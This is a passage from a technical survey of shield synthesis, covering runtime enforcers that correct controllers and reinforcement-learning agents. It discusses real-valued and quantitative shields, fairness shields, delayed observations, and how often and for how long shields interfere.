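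The new shield differs slightly from the 2016 shield. In the earlier run on the ARM bus, it would copy the start signal that the 2016 shield suppressed, because the signal is legal from the new shield's own state. A long horizon creates a different risk, that a burst-error shield will change a correct output to improve the expected match later, because its specification does not forbid starting a deviation early.

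### From Boolean corrections to real numbers

Counting changed bits can fail altogether when the bits stand for conditions on real numbers. In *Shield Synthesis for Real*, Wu and colleagues give an example from engine control, where the signal μ is the relative error of the air-fuel ratio. In power mode |μ| must stay below 0.2, and after the switch to normal mode, below 0.02. A Boolean shield represents these conditions as two bits, B1 for |μ| < 0.2 and B2 for |μ| < 0.02.

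Suppose the engine has just entered normal mode and μ is 0.5, so both bits are false. The rule requires B2 to be true. The correction that changes the fewest bits sets B2 to true and leaves B1 false. This output meets the Boolean shield's specification, but no value of μ matches it, because no number is both below 0.02 and at least 0.2 in size.

Asking the shield for another correction at run time would not solve the problem reliably. The next one might be impossible too, and the shield has to answer within the same step. Wu and colleagues therefore remove impossible combinations during synthesis, with two additional automata:

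- A feasibility automaton marks combinations of output bits that no real values satisfy. The shield must never emit them.
- A relaxation automaton marks inputs and design outputs that cannot occur, either because the conditions contradict each other or because of physical facts, such as that time does not run backwards. The shield may do anything after them.

The program first solves the ordinary Boolean game, then combines its winning region with these automata and solves the result as a new safety game. Every Boolean correction in the final shield has at least one real-valued solution.

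There are usually infinitely many. If the rule is |μ| < 0.2, both −0.19 and 0 are legal, but a jump to either could disturb the rest of the engine. The shield therefore solves a linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints, that minimizes

| vᵢ − (vᵢ₋₁ + … + vᵢ₋N) / N |

where vᵢ is the corrected value and the other terms are the N most recent values. The correction is thus close to the signal's recent average and not to the rejected output. If the average is 0.15 and the design emits 0.5, the shield emits 0.15, although 0.19 would be closer to the design's output. This makes sense if the error is a meaningless spike. If the design had a good reason to change the signal quickly, the shield holds it back more than the rule requires.

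To save time, the shield first predicts the value by regression on recent values and calls the linear-program solver only if the prediction breaks a rule. Wu and colleagues tested 13 specifications from seven applications, including driving, drones and glucose control. Synthesis took at most 1.15 seconds. A step without a correction took less than a microsecond, and a step with one took less than half a millisecond. In four of the 13 cases, however, steps with a successful prediction were slower on average than steps that needed the solver.

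### The nearest safe value

In *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues extend shields to temporal logic over richer data, such as integers, real numbers and arrays. In their running example, the environment controls an integer x and the design controls an integer y. If x is below 10, the next y must be above 9. If x is at least 10, the current y must be at most x. Suppose x is 5 and then 10, and the design responds to the 10 with y = 11. The first rule requires y to be above 9 and the second requires it to be at most 10, so the shield has to emit 10.

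When several values are safe, the shield can minimize |y − y′|, the distance between the design's output y and the correction y′. The solver treats the safety rules as hard constraints and closeness as a soft one, so it never breaks a safety rule to get a closer value.

The nearest value within one Boolean combination may not be the nearest safe value. Suppose an output is safe if it is at most 3 or at least 10, and the design emits 9. If the Boolean part of the shield has already chosen "at most 3", the best correction is 3, which is 6 away, even though 10 is also safe and only 1 away. A shield can avoid this by comparing the nearest values from every safe combination. Rodríguez and colleagues prove that a closest safe value always exists for integers. For real numbers with a strict bound such as y < 10, one may not exist, because for every legal value there is another closer to 10.

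Comparing all safe combinations requires the winning region. The other construction uses a single controller, which fixes one combination at each step. It is quicker to compute, but it changes any output that doesn't match the controller's choice, even a safe one. This violates the 2015 definition, which requires a shield to copy the design until the first wrong output. Simplifying the Boolean abstraction to save time can make the winning-region version reject safe outputs too. The paper presents this as a choice for the designer, who may prefer a more intrusive shield in a critical task.

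Neither version accounts for later corrections. Choosing the nearest value now may lead to a state where the shield has to make larger changes. This happens, for example, if the shield slows the motor and the controller then speeds it up.

The search for the nearest value adds little time. On the 13 specifications from *Shield Synthesis for Real*, computing the output took 0.157 milliseconds on average without the search and 0.171 with it. For the older method, Wu and colleagues report separate times for steps where the prediction succeeds and steps where it fails, which average 0.27 and 0.29 milliseconds. The method of Rodríguez and colleagues is therefore less than twice as fast. They quote 0.557 milliseconds for the older method, which would make theirs about 3.5 times as fast, but that figure is the sum of the two times, and each step takes only one of them. The two sets of measurements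 also probably come from different computers.

### A price on interference

Quantitative shields, also from 2019, weigh interference against poor performance. They were designed to improve trained controllers that do well on average but behave badly in unfamiliar conditions. Such a controller may break no rule, so the shield cannot wait for a wrong output before it interferes.

Their model is a game with chance. The controller picks a command, the shield keeps or changes it, and the next state of the system is random, with known probabilities. For a shield S, the value is

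val(S) = sup E[ λ · Int + (1 − λ) · Beh ]

Int is the long-run average cost of interference, and Beh is the long-run average cost of the system's behaviour. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and the supremum ranges over all controllers. The best shield minimizes this value, which is the expected cost against the worst controller.

In the main example, the shield guards the traffic lights at a junction. Each command it changes counts as 1 unit of interference. The behaviour cost at each step is the difference between the number of cars waiting north and south and the number waiting east and west. With λ = 0.4, changing a command adds 0.4 to the total and each car of difference adds 0.6 per step, so a change lowers the total even if it reduces the difference by only one car for a single step.

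The shield may therefore interfere even when the controller has made no error. The 2015 condition of minimum deviation forbids this, but the quantitative objective allows any change whose savings outweigh the penalty for interfering. With λ = 0.8, the same change would have to save more than four car-steps, so a higher λ suits a controller that the designer trusts more.

The costs can also depend on the past. A designer could assign a cost of 1 to the first change and 2 to each one that directly follows another, which favours short interventions without imposing a limit. Safety rules can also be expressed as costs, but they are then no longer absolute, because a long-run average is not changed by any finite number of violations.

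An optimal shield for this game needs no memory beyond the current game state, so a lookup table can store it. The researchers computed one with strategy iteration, which starts from some strategy and improves it repeatedly. This can take exponential time in the worst case but usually needs few rounds, and here synthesis took minutes. The table for one junction had 2,592 entries and took up about 60 kilobytes, compared with 3 megabytes for the neural network it corrected.

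They tested the shields in a traffic simulator and measured the total time that cars spent waiting:

- In traffic like that used for training, the shield interfered well under 10% of the time for most values of λ. With a low λ it interfered often and made waiting times worse, because its own routing was cruder than the controller's. At λ = 0.4 it improved them. From λ = 0.5 it never interfered.
- In rush-hour traffic that the controller had not trained on, shields that gave priority to the busier direction reduced waiting for most values of λ below 0.7.
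- One badly trained controller got stuck halfway through a simulation and kept the main road red. The shield got traffic moving again with 20 changes in total.

The stuck light violates only a liveness property, so a shield that intervenes only on a wrong output would never have intervened. The quantitative shield did so because the queue was growing.

The guarantee covers only the simplified model of the junction, which caps the queues and assumes fixed arrival probabilities. Treating the controller as an opponent is also crude, since both it and the shield are meant to reduce waiting. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) keeps the two costs but computes each junction's shield from a Markov decision process, a model with random transitions and a single decision-maker, so the shield has no opponent. The shield's quality then depends on how well the probabilities describe the traffic.

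### Fairness at the lowest expected cost

Fairness shields combine a hard rule with a cost. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) considers a classifier that accepts or rejects people one at a time. By a fixed deadline T, the measured bias between two groups must not exceed a threshold κ. The bias can be, for instance, the difference between the groups' acceptance rates (demographic parity).

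For each person, the shield sees the group, the recommended decision and a cost c for reversing it. It must keep the bias within κ at the deadline on every run, and among the shields that do so it has the lowest expected total cost. Backward computation gives the minimum expected cost v for each history τ:

v(τ) = Σ θ(x) · min{ v(τ, keep), v(τ, reverse) + c }

The sum covers every possible next case x, where θ(x) is the probability of x. At the deadline, v is 0 if the bias is within κ and infinite otherwise, so the shield never takes a path that could end in a violation.

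Under this objective, a shield may also interfere before it has to. Suppose it must reverse exactly one of two remaining decisions. The current candidate is borderline, so reversing that decision costs 1. The last candidate is equally likely to be borderline, at a cost of 1, or clear-cut, at a cost of 5. Waiting has an expected cost of 3, so the shield reverses the current decision, even though the bias rule would still allow it to wait.

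The bias depends only on a few counts, such as how many people from each group have appeared and how many the shield has accepted. Computing v for these counts takes polynomial time, whereas a table of all histories would grow exponentially with T. If the assumed probabilities θ are inaccurate, the shield may interfere more than necessary, but the fairness guarantee still holds.

Cano and colleagues tested the shields on four standard datasets, with a constant cost for each reversal. Without a shield, 44% of runs broke the limit for demographic parity, and 65% broke it for equal opportunity, which compares acceptance rates among qualified people only. With a shield, none did. At a threshold of 0.1, the shields reduced accuracy by less than 9 percentage points in every demographic-parity test, but by anywhere from under 2 to about 60 points for equal opportunity. Guaranteeing the limit on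 every run can therefore greatly reduce accuracy, even when the shield minimizes expected cost.

Fairness rules that apply at the end of every period are harder to enforce, because two periods can each be fair while their combination is not. For example, one group may appear mostly in a period when the classifier accepts nobody, and the other mostly in a period when it accepts many. Recomputing the shield at the start of each period, using the counts from past periods, kept every test run fair, while reusing the same shield kept 95.7% of runs fair for demographic parity.

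These shields switch abruptly between leaving the classifier alone and overruling it. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, replace the switch with a probability of intervening. Their simplest example is a website that shows advertisements from companies A and B, which have bid the same amount. A's share should approach 50% and stay between 40% and 60% after an initial period. If a decision would move the share the wrong way, the shield reverses it with probability ζ, which grows as the share moves away from a chosen point.

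If the website picks A with probability p, a share of μ* below p is the long-run result exactly when

ζ(μ*) = (p − μ*) / p

For p = 0.65 and μ* = 0.5, ζ must be about 0.23. The shield then reverses 23% of the decisions for A, or 15% of all decisions. No shield could reach an even split with fewer reversals, because each one changes the count for A by only one. A shield that only held A's share at the 60% limit would reverse about 5% of all decisions, so most of the interference comes from requiring an even split in the long run.

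Such a shield can keep the share within its limits with high probability, but not with certainty. A steeper function ζ makes violations less likely but makes the shield interfere more strongly, so the synthesis program uses binary search to find the least steep function that keeps the risk of a violation below a chosen level.

### The price of forbidding an action

A shield can also restrict a system by removing actions in advance. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) does this for AI agents that operate software tools. The shield D lists the permitted actions D(s) in each state s. Among all lists that keep an upper bound on the agent's risk at or below ε, the best one maximizes

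Π(D) = Σ ρ(s, a) · 1[a ∈ D(s)]

Here ρ(s, a) is how often a reference policy for the task takes action a in state s, and the last factor is 1 if the shield permits a and 0 otherwise. A safe list always exists because halting is always permitted, but the safest list may permit only halting.

Finding the best list would mean comparing a huge number of combinations, so the program removes one action at a time, starting with the one that reduces risk most per unit of lost freedom, until the bound falls to ε. The result always meets the bound but may forbid more actions than necessary.

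This measure gives almost no penalty for forbidding actions that the task never uses, so the shield blocks steps into a hazard and leaves the agent's normal routes open. But some important actions are rare. An agent may need to restore a backup only once a year, and a penalty based on frequency of use would make that one of the first actions the shield forbids if it carried any risk.

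## Shields around learning agents, 2018 to 2026

Much of the research on shields since 2018 concerns reinforcement learning. At each step, an agent observes the current state, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. The agent uses trial and error to learn a policy, a rule for choosing actions that earn as much reward as possible. Some of the actions it tries may be dangerous, so a shield can be useful both during and after training. The usual shields for learning agents have no k-step limit, and often don't need one, because an agent that observes the result of a correction can choose its next action from there.

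### Listing safe actions or replacing unsafe ones

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017; AAAI 2018) described two ways to attach a shield to an agent. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. A pre-shield never overrules a choice, so how long a deviation lasts is a question only for post-shields.

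Both kinds of shield come from a safety game that combines the safety automaton with a coarse model of the environment. In one example, a water tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The agent must learn to run the tank using little energy. The shield stops it from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and the level must stay below 100.

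Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield forbids an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and the run so far, taking that action could lead to a violation that the shield cannot prevent. Later papers call such shields maximally permissive. This property restricts which actions the shield rejects but not which replacements it picks, and the 2017 construction picks an arbitrary safe one.

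### Why control can return at the next step

This post-shield is much simpler than the shields of 2015 to 2017. It tracks only the run that the executed actions produce, and uses the run's current state to check each new action. It has no violation monitor, deviation monitor or counter.

With a circuit or planner that never learns of a correction, such a shield could go on deviating indefinitely, as in the drone mission. A learning agent normally gets new information at every step. Let xₜ be the true state at step t, including the state of the safety automaton, and let π be the agent's policy. The shield executes

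aₜ′ = π(xₜ) if π(xₜ) is safe in xₜ, and some other safe action otherwise.

The next state, xₜ₊₁, results from the executed action, not the rejected one. The agent observes xₜ₊₁ and proposes π(xₜ₊₁), which the shield copies if it is safe in xₜ₊₁. The shield therefore deviates only at steps where the agent's proposal is unsafe. In the 2015 count, where k includes the step of the error, every recovery takes one step.

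Alshiekh and colleagues do not state this result. It is a derivation from their definitions and the 2015 one, and it needs the following assumptions:

- The agent observes the full current state without delay, including the state of the safety automaton.
- The agent's next action depends only on that state, not on a stored plan or a record of its own earlier proposals.
- The model behind the shield covers everything the environment can do, so a safe action is always available.

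The derivation also relies on a different notion of error. The 2015 violation monitor evaluates an output using the design's possible states, while the post-shield evaluates an action using the system's actual state. The table shows the effect at a crossing of two roads, where a shield makes a poor correction from gg to rg, first for a controller that does not observe the lights and then for an agent that does.

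| Step | Controller | Lights | Agent | Lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rr | rr | rr | rr |
| 2 | gg (wrong) | rg | gg (wrong) | rg |
| 3 | gr | rr (corrected) | rr | rr (copied) |
| 4 | gr | gr | gr | gr |

The lights are the same in both cases, so drivers on the first road wait equally long. The agent's recovery is shorter only because the agent proposes the intermediate rr itself. If the shield had corrected gg to rr, the first road could have had its green light at step 3 in both cases. The choice of correction still matters for a learning agent, but k no longer measures the difference it makes.

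The same reasoning applies to specifications that have no k-stabilizing shield. In the case of the two incompatible output patterns, an agent that observes which one the shield has chosen can follow it from the next step. If the agent keeps proposing the other pattern, each proposal counts as a new error.

### Hidden states, stored plans and wrong models

A post-shield also works with an agent that observes the environment but not the state of the safety automaton, but a single rule can then cause several deviations in a row. Suppose the tank's agent observes only the water level, and its policy closes the valve at 50 litres or more. If the valve has just opened and the level has reached 50, the shield has to keep the valve open for two more seconds. The level cannot fall in that time, so the agent proposes closing the valve at both steps and the shield overrules it twice. An agent that also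 observed how long the valve had been open could learn to wait.

Alshiekh and colleagues generally require the learner to observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. The shield and the environment then form a single decision problem, and any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges on the shielded one. The shield must also choose its replacement actions by a fixed rule.

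Stored plans can reintroduce a mismatch between where an agent assumes it is and where it actually is. Suppose a robot plans five moves and carries them out without checking its position, and the shield blocks the second. The robot is then one cell behind its plan. If the plan uses relative moves such as "go east", the remaining moves may all be safe, in which case the shield passes them through unchanged and the robot ends up in the wrong cell. If the plan names absolute positions, the shield may have to keep overriding the robot's moves until the planned and actual positions match.

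An incorrect model can also prolong interference if the system leaves the winning region. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, notes that a shield needs a fallback for this case. It could execute a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or allow only the safest action available. The shield may then overrule the agent for as long as the system stays outside the region, and the definition sets no limit on that time.

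### Delayed observations

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) presents shields for systems whose observations arrive up to δ steps late. Such a shield receives an old state and the actions executed since then, but not the current state. It permits an action only if safety remains guaranteed for every state the system could be in now.

Delay also means that if the shield corrects an action at step n, the agent first observes the result at step n + δ + 1. Until then, the agent may propose actions as if its own action had been executed. By a derivation similar to the previous one, one correction can lead to δ + 1 consecutive steps of deviation, and any further correction during that time restarts the wait. Telling the agent immediately which action the shield executed would remove this source of error, but the agent would still be uncertain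 about what the environment had done.

The team tested its shields in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a deliberately reckless driver. In one scenario, the shield had to avoid a collision with another car at an uncontrolled intersection. When there was no delay, it braked continuously until the danger had passed. With longer delays, it braked earlier and interfered for longer. It also switched on and off several times, because it allowed for worst-case behaviour by the other car that often did not occur. In a second scenario, with pedestrians, the shield occasionally had no permitted action left because the simulator's continuous motion did not fit the discrete model exactly, but no violation followed.

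Cano Córdoba and colleagues counted interventions in a grid world where a robot collects treasures while a child chases it. They compared two rules for choosing a replacement action. The robustness rule gives priority to states many steps from any unsafe state, while the controllability rule gives priority to states that would stay safe under a long delay. Each figure is the average of 100 runs of 2,000 steps.

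| Delay (steps) | Interventions, robustness | Treasures, robustness | Interventions, controllability | Treasures, controllability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.9 | 42.5 | 85.0 | 41.3 |
| 1 | 107.5 | 34.3 | 95.9 | 33.9 |
| 2 | 114.1 | 31.5 | 106.9 | 31.8 |
| 3 | 122.0 | 26.8 | 122.7 | 27.5 |

With the robustness rule, a delay of three steps raises the share of steps with an intervention from 4.5% to 6.1% and reduces the number of treasures by 37%. This drop is far larger than the extra interventions alone would suggest. Each intervention may reduce the number of treasures more under delay, because the shield keeps the robot further from the child's last known position. The controllability rule needs 6% to 11% fewer interventions for delays of up to two steps, but no fewer for three. The team computed controllability only up to a delay of three, so at that delay the rule probably has little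 basis for distinguishing states.

The robot's behaviour was programmed, not learned, so these figures do not measure how a learning agent would adapt to the delay. They also count interventions without recording how many occurred in a row, so they cannot be used to test the bound of δ + 1 steps. *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano's 2025 thesis, includes pre-shields for delayed observations as well as post-shields.

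### Safe detours and repeated proposals

If observations are incomplete, a shield may have to undo an agent's progress. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) gives an example called Refuel, in which an agent whose moves have uncertain effects must reach a goal without running out of fuel. Just before the agent gets too far from a recharging station, the shield makes it go back and recharge. The agent may need several attempts to reach the goal.

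In very short episodes, an agent without a shield can score higher. It often reaches the goal in under 13 steps by risking an empty tank, while the shielded agent may not reach it at all. The difference fades in longer episodes, because the shielded agent has more chances for its moves to turn out well. The shielded agent scores lower here because its detours take time, which a count of deviations would not measure.

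Even without uncertainty, an agent can also lose time if it keeps proposing the same unsafe action. Suppose a robot in a corridor always tries to move east, the cell east of cell 4 is unsafe, and the shield replaces an unsafe move with a move west. At cell 4, the shield sends the robot back to cell 3, then allows its next move east to cell 4. Each recovery takes only one step, but this cycle repeats forever, so the shield intervenes at every other step and the robot makes no progress.

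Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, say that if a shield waits until the agent is about to take an unsafe action, the system may oscillate at the edge of the safe region, or the robot may get stuck and never finish its task. Their shield instead checks whether the agent's policy would stay safe for the next N steps. If not, the shield simulates the nearby states with its own corrections included, updates a temporary copy of the agent's estimates of future reward, and uses the updated estimates to choose an action.

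In the corridor, such a simulation could show that moving east leads only to more corrections, so the robot could look for another route. The simulation finds the best shielded behaviour if the environment stays the same, the model is complete, the horizon covers every state the agent can reach, and the simulation runs long enough. A shorter horizon needs less computation but may miss a better route. This shield may also change an action that is still safe, which the 2015 definition does not allow.

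### Does the agent learn to avoid interventions?

Whether interventions become rarer during training depends partly on the reward for a corrected action. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options for a post-shield. The agent can assign a penalty to its unsafe proposal, which teaches it to avoid that proposal but doesn't guarantee that it will. Or it can assign the proposal the reward that the replacement earned. The agent then has no reason to avoid unsafe proposals, because the shield always replaces them with safe actions. The final policy may still propose many unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

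Fewer interventions do not necessarily mean more reward. In one test by Alshiekh and colleagues, a robot had to visit two areas of a 15-by-9 grid in order without hitting a wall or another moving agent. The only version to find the best path let the agent rank three actions, executed the first safe one, and imposed no penalty for unsafe proposals. The versions with penalties and the versions that proposed a single action settled on worse paths. The researchers report rewards but no intervention counts, so the test does not show how often the better policy relied on the shield.

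*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* reports the number of interventions and the cost in a cruise-control test, using an agent trained for 12,000 episodes without a shield. Besides the replacement rules described earlier, the paper tests choosing replacements by the agent's own ranking of actions. Compared with random replacement, this raised interventions by 7.8%, to 14.55, and the cost by 1.1%. (The paper reports the change in cost as a reduction, but its figures show an increase.) The agent had learned its ranking without a shield, so the ranking probably did not account for later corrections.

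An agent trained with a pre-shield had a cost of 6,912, 39% lower than the 11,371 for the agent with random replacements. This difference is much larger than any effect of the replacement rule. But the pre-shield was active throughout training, while the post-shield was added only afterwards, so the test does not separate the effect of the shield's placement from that of its timing. A post-shield active during training might have achieved some of the same gain.

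These counts come from finished policies, so they do not show how the intervention rate changes as an agent learns. The researchers tested their shield with an agent that acts at random, because a trained agent may mostly act safely and so rarely trigger the shield. That is reasonable to expect of an agent that is penalized for unsafe actions, but not of one that receives the reward for the shield's replacement action without a penalty.

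### Safety, risk and reward

Shields can speed up learning as well as slow it down. In their 2025 overview, Könighofer and colleagues trained a drone to deliver packages while avoiding buildings and a second drone. The shield assumed that the second drone was trying to collide with the first. Over five runs, the shielded agent never violated the safety rule, and it learned to deliver efficiently in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed. The unshielded agent eventually reached a similar reward, after many collisions. The shield handled the hardest part of the task, so the agent had less to learn.

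In a second test, wind could push the drone off course with a probability of 5% in each cell. A shield that ruled out all risk forced the drone to fly around a building, which lowered its final reward. The team therefore built shields that permit an action if the probability of a crash within 20 steps is at most ε, assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards. With ε at 0.03 or 0.05, the drone could fly between the buildings at a slightly greater distance from them. It learned faster and earned more reward than with the strict shield or no shield.

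Such a shield interferes less, but the risks it permits can add up. The overview gives an example with a limit of 10% over four steps and an action that fails 10% of the time. The shield permits this action at every step, because the agent could still act safely afterwards. An agent that takes it four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. A shield that tracked past risks could enforce the overall limit, but it would have to forbid the action more often and would be harder to compute.

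*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a similar trade-off in a tool for pre-shields. In its test, an agent crosses slippery ground near lava, and the shield keeps it a minimum distance from the lava that depends on the risk threshold, either 0.01 or 0.001. The shielded agents earned high rewards early in training with few violations. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava. A pre-shield's interference consists of the actions it removes from the agent's list, since it makes no corrections that could be counted.

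### Adjustable interference with STARs

A safety shield cannot make an agent finish its task. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields (STARs), post-shields that also enforce liveness properties, such as visiting a certain place infinitely often. STARs can steer an agent towards a goal it would otherwise neglect, whereas the 2017 liveness-preserving shields only avoided destroying progress that the design would have made by itself.

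The agent's policy assigns a probability to each action, and the shield changes these probabilities. It sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero. It also has a list of live actions, at least one of which the agent must keep taking if it keeps returning to the states where they are available. If the policy gives a live action the probability p, and the agent has passed up n opportunities since it last took one, the shield changes the action's weight to

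p + γ · n

The shield then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1, removes any action whose probability is at or below a threshold θ, and rescales again. The count n returns to zero once the agent takes a live action. For actions that the agent must eventually stop taking, the shield subtracts a similar term. The parameter γ controls how strongly the shield interferes, and an operator can change it while the system runs, for instance to send a robot to a safe zone after an alarm.

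Suppose a state offers two actions, and the policy gives the live one a probability of 10%. With θ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, the probability rises to 55% after ten missed opportunities and to 100% after 170. With γ = 1, it reaches 55% after one miss and 100% after 17. Together, γ and θ therefore limit how many visits to the state the agent can make before taking the live action, whereas k limits how long the shield deviates.

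Anand and colleagues define minimal interference in terms of probabilities. For any fixed run length and any chosen limit, γ and θ can be set so that no run that can still meet the objective has its probability reduced by more than that limit. If the shield only has to encourage live actions, it can also keep the average difference between the original and changed probabilities as small as desired. But a weak shield may take a long time to produce the required progress.

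In tests on 383 random grids, a robot earned reward in one region and had to keep visiting another. As γ increased, the robot visited the required region more often and earned less reward. The effect was stronger where the regions were far apart, because each visit took more time away from earning reward.

Another test of STARs used a simulated lunar lander that had learned to land safely, but not on a particular pad. Each version made 200 attempts.

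| Version | Landings on the pad | Average steps to land on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| Safety shield | 31% | 8,082 |
| STARs | 87% | 4,650 |

The safety shield only prevented the lander from leaving the area or touching down outside the pad, while STARs also steered it towards the pad. The result has no proof of correctness. The shield's model was a grid of horizontal and vertical positions in which each thruster command moves the lander by one cell, whereas the simulation has eight continuous dimensions. Anand and colleagues give no intervention rates for their tests. A count of interventions would also be a poor measure of how much a shield interferes when it can make small changes to the probabilities at many steps.

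### Recovery bounds in current work

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a k-stabilizing or admissible shield for a learned policy. The standard approach is the maximally permissive shield. In their 2022 survey, *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues already treated "shield" as a common name for it. The 2025 overview requires a shield to guarantee safety and allow every safe action, but sets no limit on how long interference may last.

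Work on learning agents addresses the older concern with brief interference mainly through how a shield chooses replacement actions. Cano Córdoba and colleagues cite the 2017 work on k-stabilizing and admissible shields as a source of rules for reducing future interference, and their own robustness and controllability rules serve the same purpose. The 2022 survey also describes a criterion that a shield for several agents should change the actions of as few of them as possible. Neither approach guarantees when the shield will return control to the agents.

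Some papers from 2026 use similar terms for different things. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, use k for the highest derivative that a rule restricts, so k is 1 for a speed limit and 2 for a limit on acceleration. They equate minimal interference with maximal permissiveness. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) comes closer to a recovery bound, because it requires that a backup controller be able to return the system to a known safe set within N steps. But N limits how long the system would take to reach physically safe states, not how long the shield overrules the agent.
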